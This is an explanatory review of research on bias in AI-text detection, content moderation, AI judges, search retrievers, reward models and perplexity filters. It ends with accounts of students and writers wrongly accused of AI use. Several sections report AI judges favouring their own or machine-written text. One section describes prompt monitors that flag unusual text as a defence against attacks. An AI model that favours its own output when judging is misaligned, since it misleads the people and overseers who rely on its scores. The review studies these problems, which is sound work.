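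Even a small difference between human and machine writing can be enough to identify a source if a detector has many texts from it. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the example of deciding whether a Twitter account belongs to a bot. Unless TV is exactly zero for a single text, the TV between collections from the two possible sources quickly approaches 1 as the number of independent texts grows. If scores follow two equally wide bell curves with a TV of 0.1, the best possible accuracy is 55% for one text, about 90% for 100 texts and more than 99% for 400.

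This calculation assumes that each text is an independent sample of human writing in general, but an account usually belongs to one person with consistent writing habits. If that person's ordinary style falls on the machine side of the threshold, a detector that pools 400 of their posts will become more confident that a machine wrote them.

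## Do moderation systems wrongly flag minority dialects?

Many moderation systems wrongly flag minority dialects. In 2019, researchers found that classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive about twice as often as other tweets, partly because of how people had labelled the training data. In recent tests, some systems showed large gaps between dialects and others showed almost none. OpenAI's moderation model instead misses more harmful text when it is in dialect. Machine-generated text did not cause this bias, but it could make minority dialects even rarer in training data.

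### From labels to errors

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train hate-speech classifiers. Paid online workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in the first and 100,000 in the second. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that had learned, from census data and location-tagged tweets, which words are associated with Black and white neighbourhoods. The probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the second.

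They then trained a classifier on each collection. These are the shares of test tweets that wrongly received each label:

| Training data | Label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Second collection | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

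Overall accuracy hid the problem because the first classifier scored higher on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on those in white-aligned English (87.5%). The workers had labelled 77% of the whole collection offensive, and probably more of the dialect tweets, so a classifier could label nearly all dialect tweets offensive and seldom be wrong. The 46.3% may also include tweets that the workers had labelled as hate speech, a separate category.

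The false-positive rates in the table are measured against the workers' labels, whether or not those labels are right. If the workers wrongly labeled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier did too, that doesn't count as an error, so a classifier that perfectly copied biased labels would have a false-positive rate of zero.

To test the labels, Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. With no extra information, workers said yes for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English. Workers who were told the likely dialect said yes for 33.1%, and those asked to consider the author's likely race said yes for 30.1%. The tweets were the same, so the labels must depend partly on what annotators know about the writer. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the experiment can't show which answers were right.

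A 2022 study by Sap and others found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites the study in its review of language and culture in moderation.

### Could the groups really differ?

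If a system flags one dialect more often than another, the extra flags aren't necessarily errors. People who write in that dialect might break the rules more often, or discuss subjects that attract more flags. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) examined this objection in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, then ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose language the same dialect model strongly associated with Black or white neighbourhoods. In nine of 11 comparisons, the classifiers flagged Black-aligned tweets significantly more often. The classifier trained on a dataset Davidson had helped create showed the largest gaps. It labelled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets as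 offensive, and 4.9% and 1.9% respectively as hate speech.

Nobody had checked whether these tweets were abusive, and the two groups used different words. The form of the n-word ending in "a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets with that word, the hate-speech gap reversed, and 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets were flagged compared with 64.5% of white-aligned ones.

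By a rough estimate from these figures, the hate-speech rates would be about 3.7% and 1.8% without the tweets that contain the word. The gap shrinks from 3.0 to 1.9 percentage points, but the Black-aligned rate is still about twice the other. For the "offensive" label, leaving out this word and a common sexist insult lowers the ratio only slightly, from 2.65 to about 2.55. Other words could account for more of the difference.

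The same objection applies to Ghimire's finding that a common toxicity model scores tweets in African American English 1.8 times as toxic as the comparison tweets (0.279 against 0.148 on average). He used the dialect model's probabilities to select 10,000 tweets for each dialect, but didn't match them for subject or meaning. For example, one set includes "Smh" (short for "shaking my head"), and the other includes a cheer for a college football team. He assumed all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but acknowledges that some may not be. The model's average obscenity score was also more than twice as high for the African American English tweets, so swearing may explain part of the gap. The comparison therefore doesn't support his conclusion that the model penalises people "for saying the exact same thing in a different dialect".

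Whether a group breaks the rules more often also depends on what the rules prohibit. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Google's moderation tool Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Speakers of African American English understand both as harmless. Flagging the second sentence would be correct on a platform that bans swearing but a mistake on one that bans only abuse.

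### The same request in two dialects

A paired test can rule out most differences in subject. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, took 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful requests for AI-generated images, all in standard American English, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five other varieties of English. These are some of the results for NSFW-T, a free filter, and for OpenAI's moderation model:

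| Variety of English | Harmless requests flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful requests caught by OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

OpenAI's model flagged at most 0.3% of harmless requests in any dialect. For speakers of minority dialects, the concern with this model is that it protects them less from abuse in their own dialect.

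Kim and colleagues also tested whether NSFW-T was reacting to unfamiliar text in general. They added random typos to each standard request until it differed from the original as much as the dialect version did, as measured by another model. The typos changed the false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point on average. NSFW-T therefore seems to treat particular features of some dialects as signs of harm, unlike an anomaly detector.

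The rewriting sometimes changed more than dialect. For example, an "unmade bed" became an "unmade bed all messed up", and words like "messed up" might raise a score by themselves. No native speakers checked the results. Human rewriting can have the same problem. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes a popular set of paired tweets whose creators told workers to change vocabulary and formality as well as dialect. Paired tests are still better evidence than comparisons of unrelated tweets.

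### Too few harmless examples

A classifier may also make mistakes on a dialect because its training data contained too little of it. Kim and colleagues trained a small filter on datasets of the same size with different shares of dialect. When the data contained no dialect, the filter's false-positive rate on the five dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The gap fell to 5.2 points when dialect made up 0.5% of the data and to 0.1 points when it made up 1%.

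One per cent was only about 40 requests, so the remedy seems to need very few examples, but the task was unusually easy. The harmless and harmful requests came from different sources, which may have helped the filter tell them apart, and GPT-5.4 had written the dialect versions for both training and testing. Results also varied widely between training runs at 0% and 0.5%. A filter for real posts would probably need many more examples.

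Moderation classifiers are often built from language models, and African American English is rare in the text that developers use to train those models. In most of the 12 training collections that Deas and colleagues examined, between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents seemed to be in the dialect. These figures may be too high, because when native speakers checked a sample from one collection, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names.

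Scarcity alone can't explain the 2019 results. Davidson and colleagues note that African American English was over-represented in the first dataset that Sap and colleagues used. Its creators had searched Twitter for terms from a hate-speech dictionary, and some of those terms are common in the dialect. The training data therefore contained plenty of the dialect, but too few examples that annotators had labelled harmless. Adding more tweets found and labelled the same way would not fix this.

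### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Sabadin and colleagues cite *HateCheck*, a 2021 test by Paul Röttger and others, in which four systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs as harmless. The same systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

Even members of the groups targeted by slurs often disagree about them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators judge 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the "f-word") and a sexist slur (the "b-word"). On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Perspective API's scores generally matched the annotators' answers better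 when they imagined that the post's author was outside the targeted group.

In their audit *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave the same posts to four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective API. They compared the results with the annotators' majority view of whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means chance. On the n-word, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard, a system designed to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one.

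The systems' low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the task. When annotators barely agree, their majority view is an unreliable standard. The comparison was also unequal, because annotators were told to assume the author belonged to the group, but the models' basic prompt left this out. A second prompt included it, along with definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory". It improved results for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made them worse for Llama 3 and WildChat.

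Chance and Chang tried a similar change with ShieldGemma, which scores posts against a written policy. Adding a line that permits reclaimed language raised its F1 score for recognising such language from 0.45 to 0.64. However, the average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the system could miss more abuse.

Dialect and reclaimed slurs cause only some wrong flags. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and sorted a sample of 928 wrong flags by likely cause. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of the recorded causes, depending on the service, and reclaimed slurs for up to 10%. Neutral sentences that named a group, such as gay people or Muslims, accounted for 6% to 27%. These shares depend on how much dialect the test data contained, so they don't show how likely a harmless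 dialect post is to be flagged.

### Other languages

Kim and colleagues found the same weakness in OpenAI's model outside English. The model caught 31.9% of harmful requests in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian. It caught 27.7% in standard Arabic and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. It was not significantly more likely to flag harmless requests in the regional varieties than in the standard ones.

Some moderation systems both flag harmless text and miss hateful text in the same language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems in 11 languages, using hateful sentences without slurs and harmless ones that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. One of them, PolyGuard, wrongly flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, its highest rate in any language. It also missed 16% of the hateful Arabic sentences, more than in any other language except Hindi.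 The test sentences were deliberately difficult, so these are not everyday error rates, but native Arabic speakers averaged 86% accuracy across the two kinds of sentence.

The test used Hindi written in Latin letters, as people often write it online. A keyword filter flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, but it also missed all the hateful ones because its Hindi word list was in a different script. The lack of false flags therefore doesn't show that the filter was fair. All three researchers are affiliated with a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that keyword filters fail.

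Models that perform better in English don't necessarily perform better in other languages. The larger models in Sabadin and colleagues' test improved on a smaller one in nine languages but hardly at all in Arabic and Hindi. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models with stronger safety performance in English often had larger gaps between English and African languages.

### One threshold for two groups

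A platform can apply the same threshold to everyone and still flag one group much more often. Suppose a toxicity model's scores for harmless posts in standard English follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmless posts in a minority dialect have the same spread but a mean of 0.5. Suppose also that 100,000 of one million harmless posts are in the dialect.

| Threshold | Standard posts flagged | Dialect posts flagged | Ratio of the rates | Dialect share of all wrong flags |
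|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 | 18% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 | 34% |

Raising the score required for a flag reduces wrong flags for both groups, but dialect writers receive a larger share of those that remain. A ratio of average scores, such as Ghimire's 1.8, is therefore a poor estimate of the ratio of wrong flags, which depends on the threshold and on how each group's scores are distributed.

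The platform could equalise the false-positive rates at 2.3% by using a threshold of 2 for standard posts and 2.5 for dialect posts. The share of harmful dialect posts it catches would then depend on how the model scores them. If harmful posts in standard English have a mean of 3 and the same spread, the threshold of 2 catches 84% of them. If dialect also raises the scores of harmful posts by 0.5, the threshold of 2.5 catches 84% too, but if harmful dialect posts have a mean of only 3, it catches 69%. Sabadin and colleagues warn about this trade-off because people who write in a dialect are often the targets of abuse written in it. The platform would also have to identify each post's dialect, and the model behind Ghimire's samples classified the single word "Smh" with 90% confidence.

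### Would more machine text make the bias worse?

The bias is older than the widespread use of machine-generated text. Both 2019 studies appeared more than three years before ChatGPT and used tweets that people had written and labelled. A larger share of machine-generated text could still affect each cause differently.

Machine-generated text would most directly worsen the shortage of dialect examples. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which language models defaulted to standard English and often made grammatical errors or reproduced stereotypes when they attempted the dialect. If 1% of a platform's human posts and none of its machine posts are in a dialect, the dialect makes up 0.5% of all posts when half are machine-generated, and 0.1% when 90% are. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a fall from 1% to 0.5% was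 enough for a gap to appear. The effect should be smaller if developers add machine text to their training data without discarding any human posts, because the number of dialect examples then stays the same.

More machine text would not by itself change how annotators label a dialect post, but it could lead classifiers to learn a shortcut, as Su and colleagues' fake news classifiers did. If most of the harmless training examples were machine text in standard English and most of the abusive ones came from people, dialect would become a better predictor of abuse, even if every label were correct. Nobody seems to have tested this with dialect.

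Reclaimed slurs are hard to moderate because it is hard to know who is speaking. If most posts were machine-generated, a moderator would have more reason to doubt that a member of the community that reclaimed the slur wrote the post, even though the words would mean the same as before. A system that treats unknown authors as outsiders would then flag more community members for the way they talk to their friends.

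## Do AI judges and monitors favour machine-written text?

When language models choose between human and machine versions of the same content, they usually choose the machine version, and in most tests they do so more often than people do. Better writing explains some of this preference but probably not all of it. Many search models also rank machine text above human text, and the reward models used to train chatbots are less accurate on text in African American English. Monitors that flag unusual text could add to these disadvantages, especially if operators calibrate them on mostly machine-made traffic, but this is largely inference.

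### Where AI judges work

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or approves text in place of a person. Employers use AI judges to screen job applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, also mention their use in content moderation and education, and note that some conferences and journals are trying AI-assisted peer review. Search engines use smaller models called retrievers to rank pages by how well they match a query. Many developers train chatbots with a reward model, whose scores for possible replies shape how the chatbot learns to write.

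Xu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4, used as a judge, matched human preferences in conversations more than 80% of the time. But chatbots wrote the answers in that study, so it doesn't show how an AI judge rates human writing.

### Products, papers and films

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models wrote the machine versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human advert to a list of features, so that the models had the facts without the original prose. The same five models then served as judges. Each read a human and a machine description of the same item and chose which item to recommend, then chose again with the order reversed.

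Thirteen research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written each text. These are the shares of choices that went to the machine version:

| Item | Writer | Chosen by people | Chosen by language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
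| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and much smaller for papers and films. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, called the result for papers inconclusive because GPT-4 might simply write better abstracts.

The human figures are only a rough baseline, since just six assistants judged each category. They are also slightly too low for a fair comparison. The earlier version counted the assistants' "no preference" answers in the total but left out the models' invalid answers. In that version, people chose GPT-4's abstracts 167 times, the human ones 88 times and neither 24 times. Leaving out the undecided answers raises the machine share from 60% to 65%. A similar correction to the final figures would remove about a third of the gap between people and models for GPT-4's abstracts, but would make little difference for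 products.

The order in which texts are shown could also hide part of the models' preference. Some judges tend to choose whichever text comes first, as GPT-4 did in 73% of its film choices. Testing each pair in both orders keeps this tendency from favouring either side, but the tendency still pulls the result towards 50%. In Laurito and colleagues' example, a judge takes the first item 80% of the time and chooses the machine text in 90% of the remaining cases. Its measured preference for machine text would be only 58%.

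### Their own text or any machine text?

A judge might favour text from its own model in particular, which researchers call self-preference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested for this by reanalysing Laurito and colleagues' data. If *y*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of choices in which judge *j* picks writer *i*'s text over the human text, then:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

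Here μ is the overall level, *a*<sub>i</sub> is how well writer *i* does across all judges, *b*<sub>j</sub> is how much judge *j* favours machine text in general, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is noise. The term γ applies only when judge and writer are the same model, so it measures self-preference.

Across the three kinds of item, γ, the estimated self-preference effect, was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin also tried all 120 ways of pairing judges with writers as if each pair were the same model, and 17 of them gave an effect at least as large. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a true effect of five points, so any self-preference in it was probably small. However, each of the five judges chose GPT-4's product adverts between 77% and 95% of the time.

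Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he acknowledges that the answer matters to his business, but his calculations use public data. If he is right, an employer could not protect applicants who write without AI by choosing an AI judge from a different company than the one whose model most applicants use.

Other studies do find favouritism within families of models. Żatuchin's review describes one by Awuni and colleagues in which judges never scored their own output but still raised the scores of models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. In a study of medical answers by Philipp and colleagues, the increase was 6.6 points in one family and 11.5 in another. A company that uses one of its models to check a closely related model may therefore get a lenient review. But results vary widely. When Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality,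 eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other text.

### Job applications

Xu and colleagues used 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were widespread. They removed the short summary from each résumé and had several models write a new one from the rest. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, seeing only those two texts in random order, and picked the stronger.

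They report bias as the probability that the judge picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. If *p* is the first probability, the bias is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. A bias of 82% therefore means that the judge chose its own text 91% of the time. These are some of the results after adjusting for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé:

| Judge | Reported bias | Implied share of choices for its own text |
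|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 56% |

The bias mostly persisted but was weaker when the models only polished the human summaries. The pattern was less consistent when the choice was between two machine summaries. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than not, which fits a preference shared across models better than a strict preference for its own text.

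Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. Each of five candidates entered two résumés, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the judge, and the judge chose four of the ten for interview. The machine versions were "23% to 60% more likely" to be chosen, depending on the occupation. If the 60% compares the two versions' chances as a ratio, machine versions took about 2.5 of the four places on average. But elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for a difference between two probabilities, which would mean 3.5 places.

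These simulations give the judge very little evidence beyond the prose. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving judges more evidence. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine models scored them out of ten. The most successful writer model scored 0.45 points above average when the judges saw only the letters, but the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points when they also saw the candidates' CVs.

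Small differences can still keep someone from getting an interview. Pagan and colleagues had the 25 stronger candidates for each job use a small, free Llama model while the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. The choice of model alone pushed about two of the stronger candidates out of the top half. They expect a larger gap for people who write without AI, but their experiment included no human-written letters.

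An applicant may also face judges with opposite preferences. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, but an AI judge might well have favoured the same essays.

### Was the machine text better?

A fair judge should choose machine text if it is clearer or more informative. People preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so quality probably explains part of the models' preference for them. Quality doesn't explain the product results well, since people tended to prefer the human-written text.

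Xu and colleagues tested this more directly by asking 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when people preferred the human ones. But each comparison had only three annotators, who judged 30 pairs each, and people can disagree about what makes a good summary.

Quality explains more of the preference in some other settings. Żatuchin cites a study by Chen, Wei and colleagues in which most of strong judges' self-preference was justified on tasks with checkable answers, because their own answers were right. He also reviews a study by Roytburg and colleagues, which found that only about half of previously reported cases of self-preference passed a stricter statistical test. Style matters too. In a third study, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by between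 a third and a half.

Pagan and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to letters that closely matched the job advert and to letters that were easier to read. Once the researchers accounted for measurable features like these, knowing which model had written a letter barely helped explain its score. Letters from the two small models did poorly with every judge, so machine origin alone was not enough to earn a high score. A person who wrote in the favoured style might score as well as a machine.

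The evidence supports a bias against some human writing, but the raw percentages overstate it. The two direct comparisons with people, on products and résumé summaries, used small human panels and models from 2024 or earlier. Neither tested student essays or full peer reviews, so the size of the bias in grading and publishing is uncertain.

The same bias could affect oversight of AI systems. These results suggest that a customer might start at a disadvantage if an AI judge had to weigh their complaint against a chatbot's polished account of the same conversation, though none of the experiments tested such a case. A judge that could read the conversation itself would presumably rely less on style, as Pagan and colleagues' judges did once they had the CVs.

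### Search rankings

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human passages with machine versions of the same content. They scored the top five results for each query from −1 (all machine-written) to +1 (all human-written), giving more weight to higher positions. A score of −0.1 means machine passages received 55% of the weight.

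Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on examples of queries and relevant passages. All 70 of their scores were negative, ranging from −0.01 to −0.34, although a few were not statistically significant. The other eight retrievers had mixed results. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that older search methods, which match words, also vary in which kind of text they rank higher.

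To test whether training caused the difference, Huang and colleagues took three retrievers trained without relevance labels and trained them further on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries and labelled passages. One of them, SimCSE, favoured human text in 13 of the 14 collections before the extra training and in none afterwards. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* reports a similar reversal for Contriever on a collection of scientific claims.

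MS MARCO dates from 2016, so people wrote its passages long before ChatGPT. A filter or search model can therefore learn to favour machine text without being trained on any. The shortcut in Su and colleagues' fake news experiment was different, because it came from how machine text was labelled in the training data.

Length doesn't explain the direction of the bias. The machine passages were often shorter, but when Huang and colleagues lengthened them, the retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured them.

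These tests compare near-copies of the same passage, which makes an effect of style unusually easy to find. Live search engines can also use other signals, such as links. In Graphite's earlier analysis, most of the articles ranking in Google Search were human-written, so any bias towards machine text had not pushed human writing out of the results.

### Low perplexity as an explanation

One proposed explanation is that judges and retrievers favour predictable text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that retrievers built on language models overrate documents with low perplexity. Żatuchin cites a similar finding by Wataoka and colleagues that AI judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it. This could explain both self-preference and a shared preference for machine text, because a language model's text tends to be predictable to that model and often to other models too.

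Huang and colleagues suggest how a retriever could learn such a preference. In MS MARCO, passages that annotators had marked as relevant had lower perplexity on average than the rest of the collection and contained slightly rarer, more specific words. Machine passages differed from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learned to treat these features as signs of relevance would rank machine text higher.

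But the measured link between perplexity and ranking is very weak. Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and the retrievers' scores was between −0.033 and −0.021, so perplexity accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Most of the variation in ordinary searches comes from the topic, though, and a small preference could still decide between two versions of the same passage.

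*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* added a word-predicting layer to trained retrievers to measure how predictable each text was to the retriever itself, rather than to a separate language model. This measure agreed with relevance about as often as chance, which is evidence against perplexity as the main cause of the bias.

Instructions can also reduce the preference. When Xu and colleagues told judges to ignore whether a person or an AI had written each summary, Llama's bias fell from 79% to 30%, though DeepSeek-V3's fell only from 72% to 60%. An instruction would be unlikely to have such a strong effect if judges were simply reacting to perplexity, so predictability is probably one of several features they reward.

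### Dialect in reward models

If predictable text has an advantage, writing in African American English should be at a disadvantage. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested this on 17 reward models. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used fixed rules to translate everything into African American English. A reward model was correct if it scored the better reply higher.

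Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. Some errors involved safety. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In standard English, a reward model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that gave out a PIN, but it reversed the ranking in the dialect version.

All 17 models also scored standard-English replies higher than dialect versions of the same replies, even when the prompt was in dialect, where the differences ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training a chatbot with such a reward model would push it to answer in standard English, whatever the user wrote. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English.

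The results were quite different for human-written text. Mire and colleagues compared 2,365 dialect texts written by people, mostly tweets, with standard-English versions. Six reward models significantly favoured standard English, nine favoured the dialect and two showed no significant preference. The rule-based translations may have contained awkward wording that the models penalised. But the tweets had no prompts and were unlike the replies that reward models usually score. The evidence that reward models generally disfavour real dialect writing is therefore weaker than the translated examples suggest.

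*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* makes the opposite criticism, that synthetic dialect text understates the effects of real dialect. It cites two other studies as evidence but doesn't test this itself. Its experiment used real tweets, split into an opening and a continuation. The standard-English continuation was more predictable to all six language models, even after an opening in dialect.

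The models differed more when they had to pick a continuation. After a dialect opening, Phi-4 picked standard English 59.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 did so about 50% of the time, and Gemma-3 picked the dialect 63.4% of the time. But on a separate set of tweets in the same study, Gemma-3 picked the dialect only 42.9% of the time, so it may not be a real exception.

Dialect also affected how the models classified posts as positive, negative or neutral. To limit the effect of translation errors, the study looked at posts whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these posts still received a different label in standard English. An AI judge that assesses the tone of a complaint or a job application could make similar errors.

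### Filters for unusual text

Some monitors look for unusual text instead of comparing two candidates. For example, a perplexity filter on a chatbot flags prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability, because some attacks contain strings of near-random characters. It might stop the post that begins "But I ain't doing no dishes", as might a training-data filter that discards high-perplexity text.

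The dialect study gives an idea of the risk. On its test tweets, Phi-4 had an average perplexity of 124 for the dialect versions and 27 for the standard ones. If a filter used Phi-4 with a perplexity limit of 100, the limit would fall between those averages. The averages don't give a false-positive rate, which would depend on how widely the scores vary and on the limit an operator chose. None of the studies described here measured how often prompt filters block harmless messages in dialect or in languages other than English.

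The evidence is better for filters that clean training data. In Deas and colleagues' tests, most of these filters removed African American English disproportionately. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, connect this to later problems, because models trained on little text in a dialect handle it poorly. A perplexity filter built on such a model would then rate the dialect as even less predictable, though this is an inference from how perplexity works.

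Calibration on mostly machine-made traffic could make the problem worse. Suppose an operator can review 10,000 prompts out of every million, and so sets the threshold to flag the most unusual 1%. Suppose also that people write all of the most unusual prompts, because machine prompts are more predictable. If *h* is the human share of the traffic, the share of human prompts flagged is:

$$\text{human flag rate} = \frac{1\%}{h}$$

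In the last column of the table, the scores of standard-English human prompts follow a bell curve, and dialect prompts score one standard deviation higher on average. Dialect prompts are too rare to affect the threshold. All the numbers are invented.

| Machine share of traffic | Prompts flagged per million | Standard-English human prompts flagged | Dialect prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.1% | 10% |
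| 50% | 10,000 | 2% | 15% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 10% | 39% |

The operator would see the same number of alerts throughout, even as the risk of a flag rose about ninefold for standard-English human prompts and fourfold for dialect prompts. In the earlier illustration, which used a mean and standard deviation, the filter did almost no harm to human writers when the shares were equal. That would not happen with a fixed quota of alerts, because the filter must always flag something.

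The inference depends on machine prompts being predictable, which may not be true everywhere. Automated agents can send computer code, tables and long strings of identifiers, and a filter might score these as more unusual than ordinary human sentences. In that case, more machine traffic would raise the threshold and make human writers less likely to be flagged, although the operator would spend more time reviewing harmless machine prompts.

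## How can wrong flags be prevented and corrected?

Institutions can prevent many wrong flags by choosing an accurate detector, testing it on human writing similar to what they will check, and setting a strict threshold. Some writers will still be more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Institutions therefore also need independent evidence before they punish anyone, and writers need a way to contest the decision. Since 2025, courts and an ombudsman have sided with several accused students, mostly because the evidence was weak or the procedure was unfair, but they seldom decided who had written the text.

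### What a wrong flag can cost

In November 2024, Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a score of 100% from Turnitin's detector. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. According to the newspaper Newsday, a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. Newby sued, and his mother says the family spent six figures on legal costs.

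In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Judge Marber (2026) annulled the finding against Newby and ordered the university to clear his record. The professor's later email to Newby undermined the original accusation, because it advised him to remind the university's integrity officer that AI had not written the essay. The officer had failed to consider results from two other detectors that labelled the essay human, and had also handled the appeal against his own decision. Marber did not rule on whether Newby had used AI.

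*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a nursing student at Australian Catholic University who waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, which she believes is partly why she didn't get a graduate job. Internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls those figures "substantially overstated" and says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. That quarter isn't a false-positive rate, because the referrals included other kinds of misconduct and a dismissal may only mean that the evidence was weak.

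Writers outside universities often have no formal hearing to establish what happened. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the ghostwriter Sally McGraw says that several detectors flagged a sample she had written herself and that she lost a book proposal as a result. The client confirms using detectors but says she chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose.

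The best-known publishing case is even less clear. Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 over suspected AI use. The novelist says that her writing was original but that a friend who edited the book had used AI without telling her, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). The publishing commentator Friedman points out that the first evidence came from readers who analysed the prose, so the case is poor evidence about detectors.

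| Case | Established | Disputed or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Adelphi student | A court annulled the finding for lack of a valid basis and fair procedure | Whether he used AI |
| Australian nursing student | The university cleared her after six months | Whether the delay cost her a job |
| Ghostwriter | The client ran her sample through detectors | Whether the flag was wrong, and whether it cost her the work |
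| *Shy Girl* | Hachette cancelled the book | Who used AI, and how much |

### Testing the detector first

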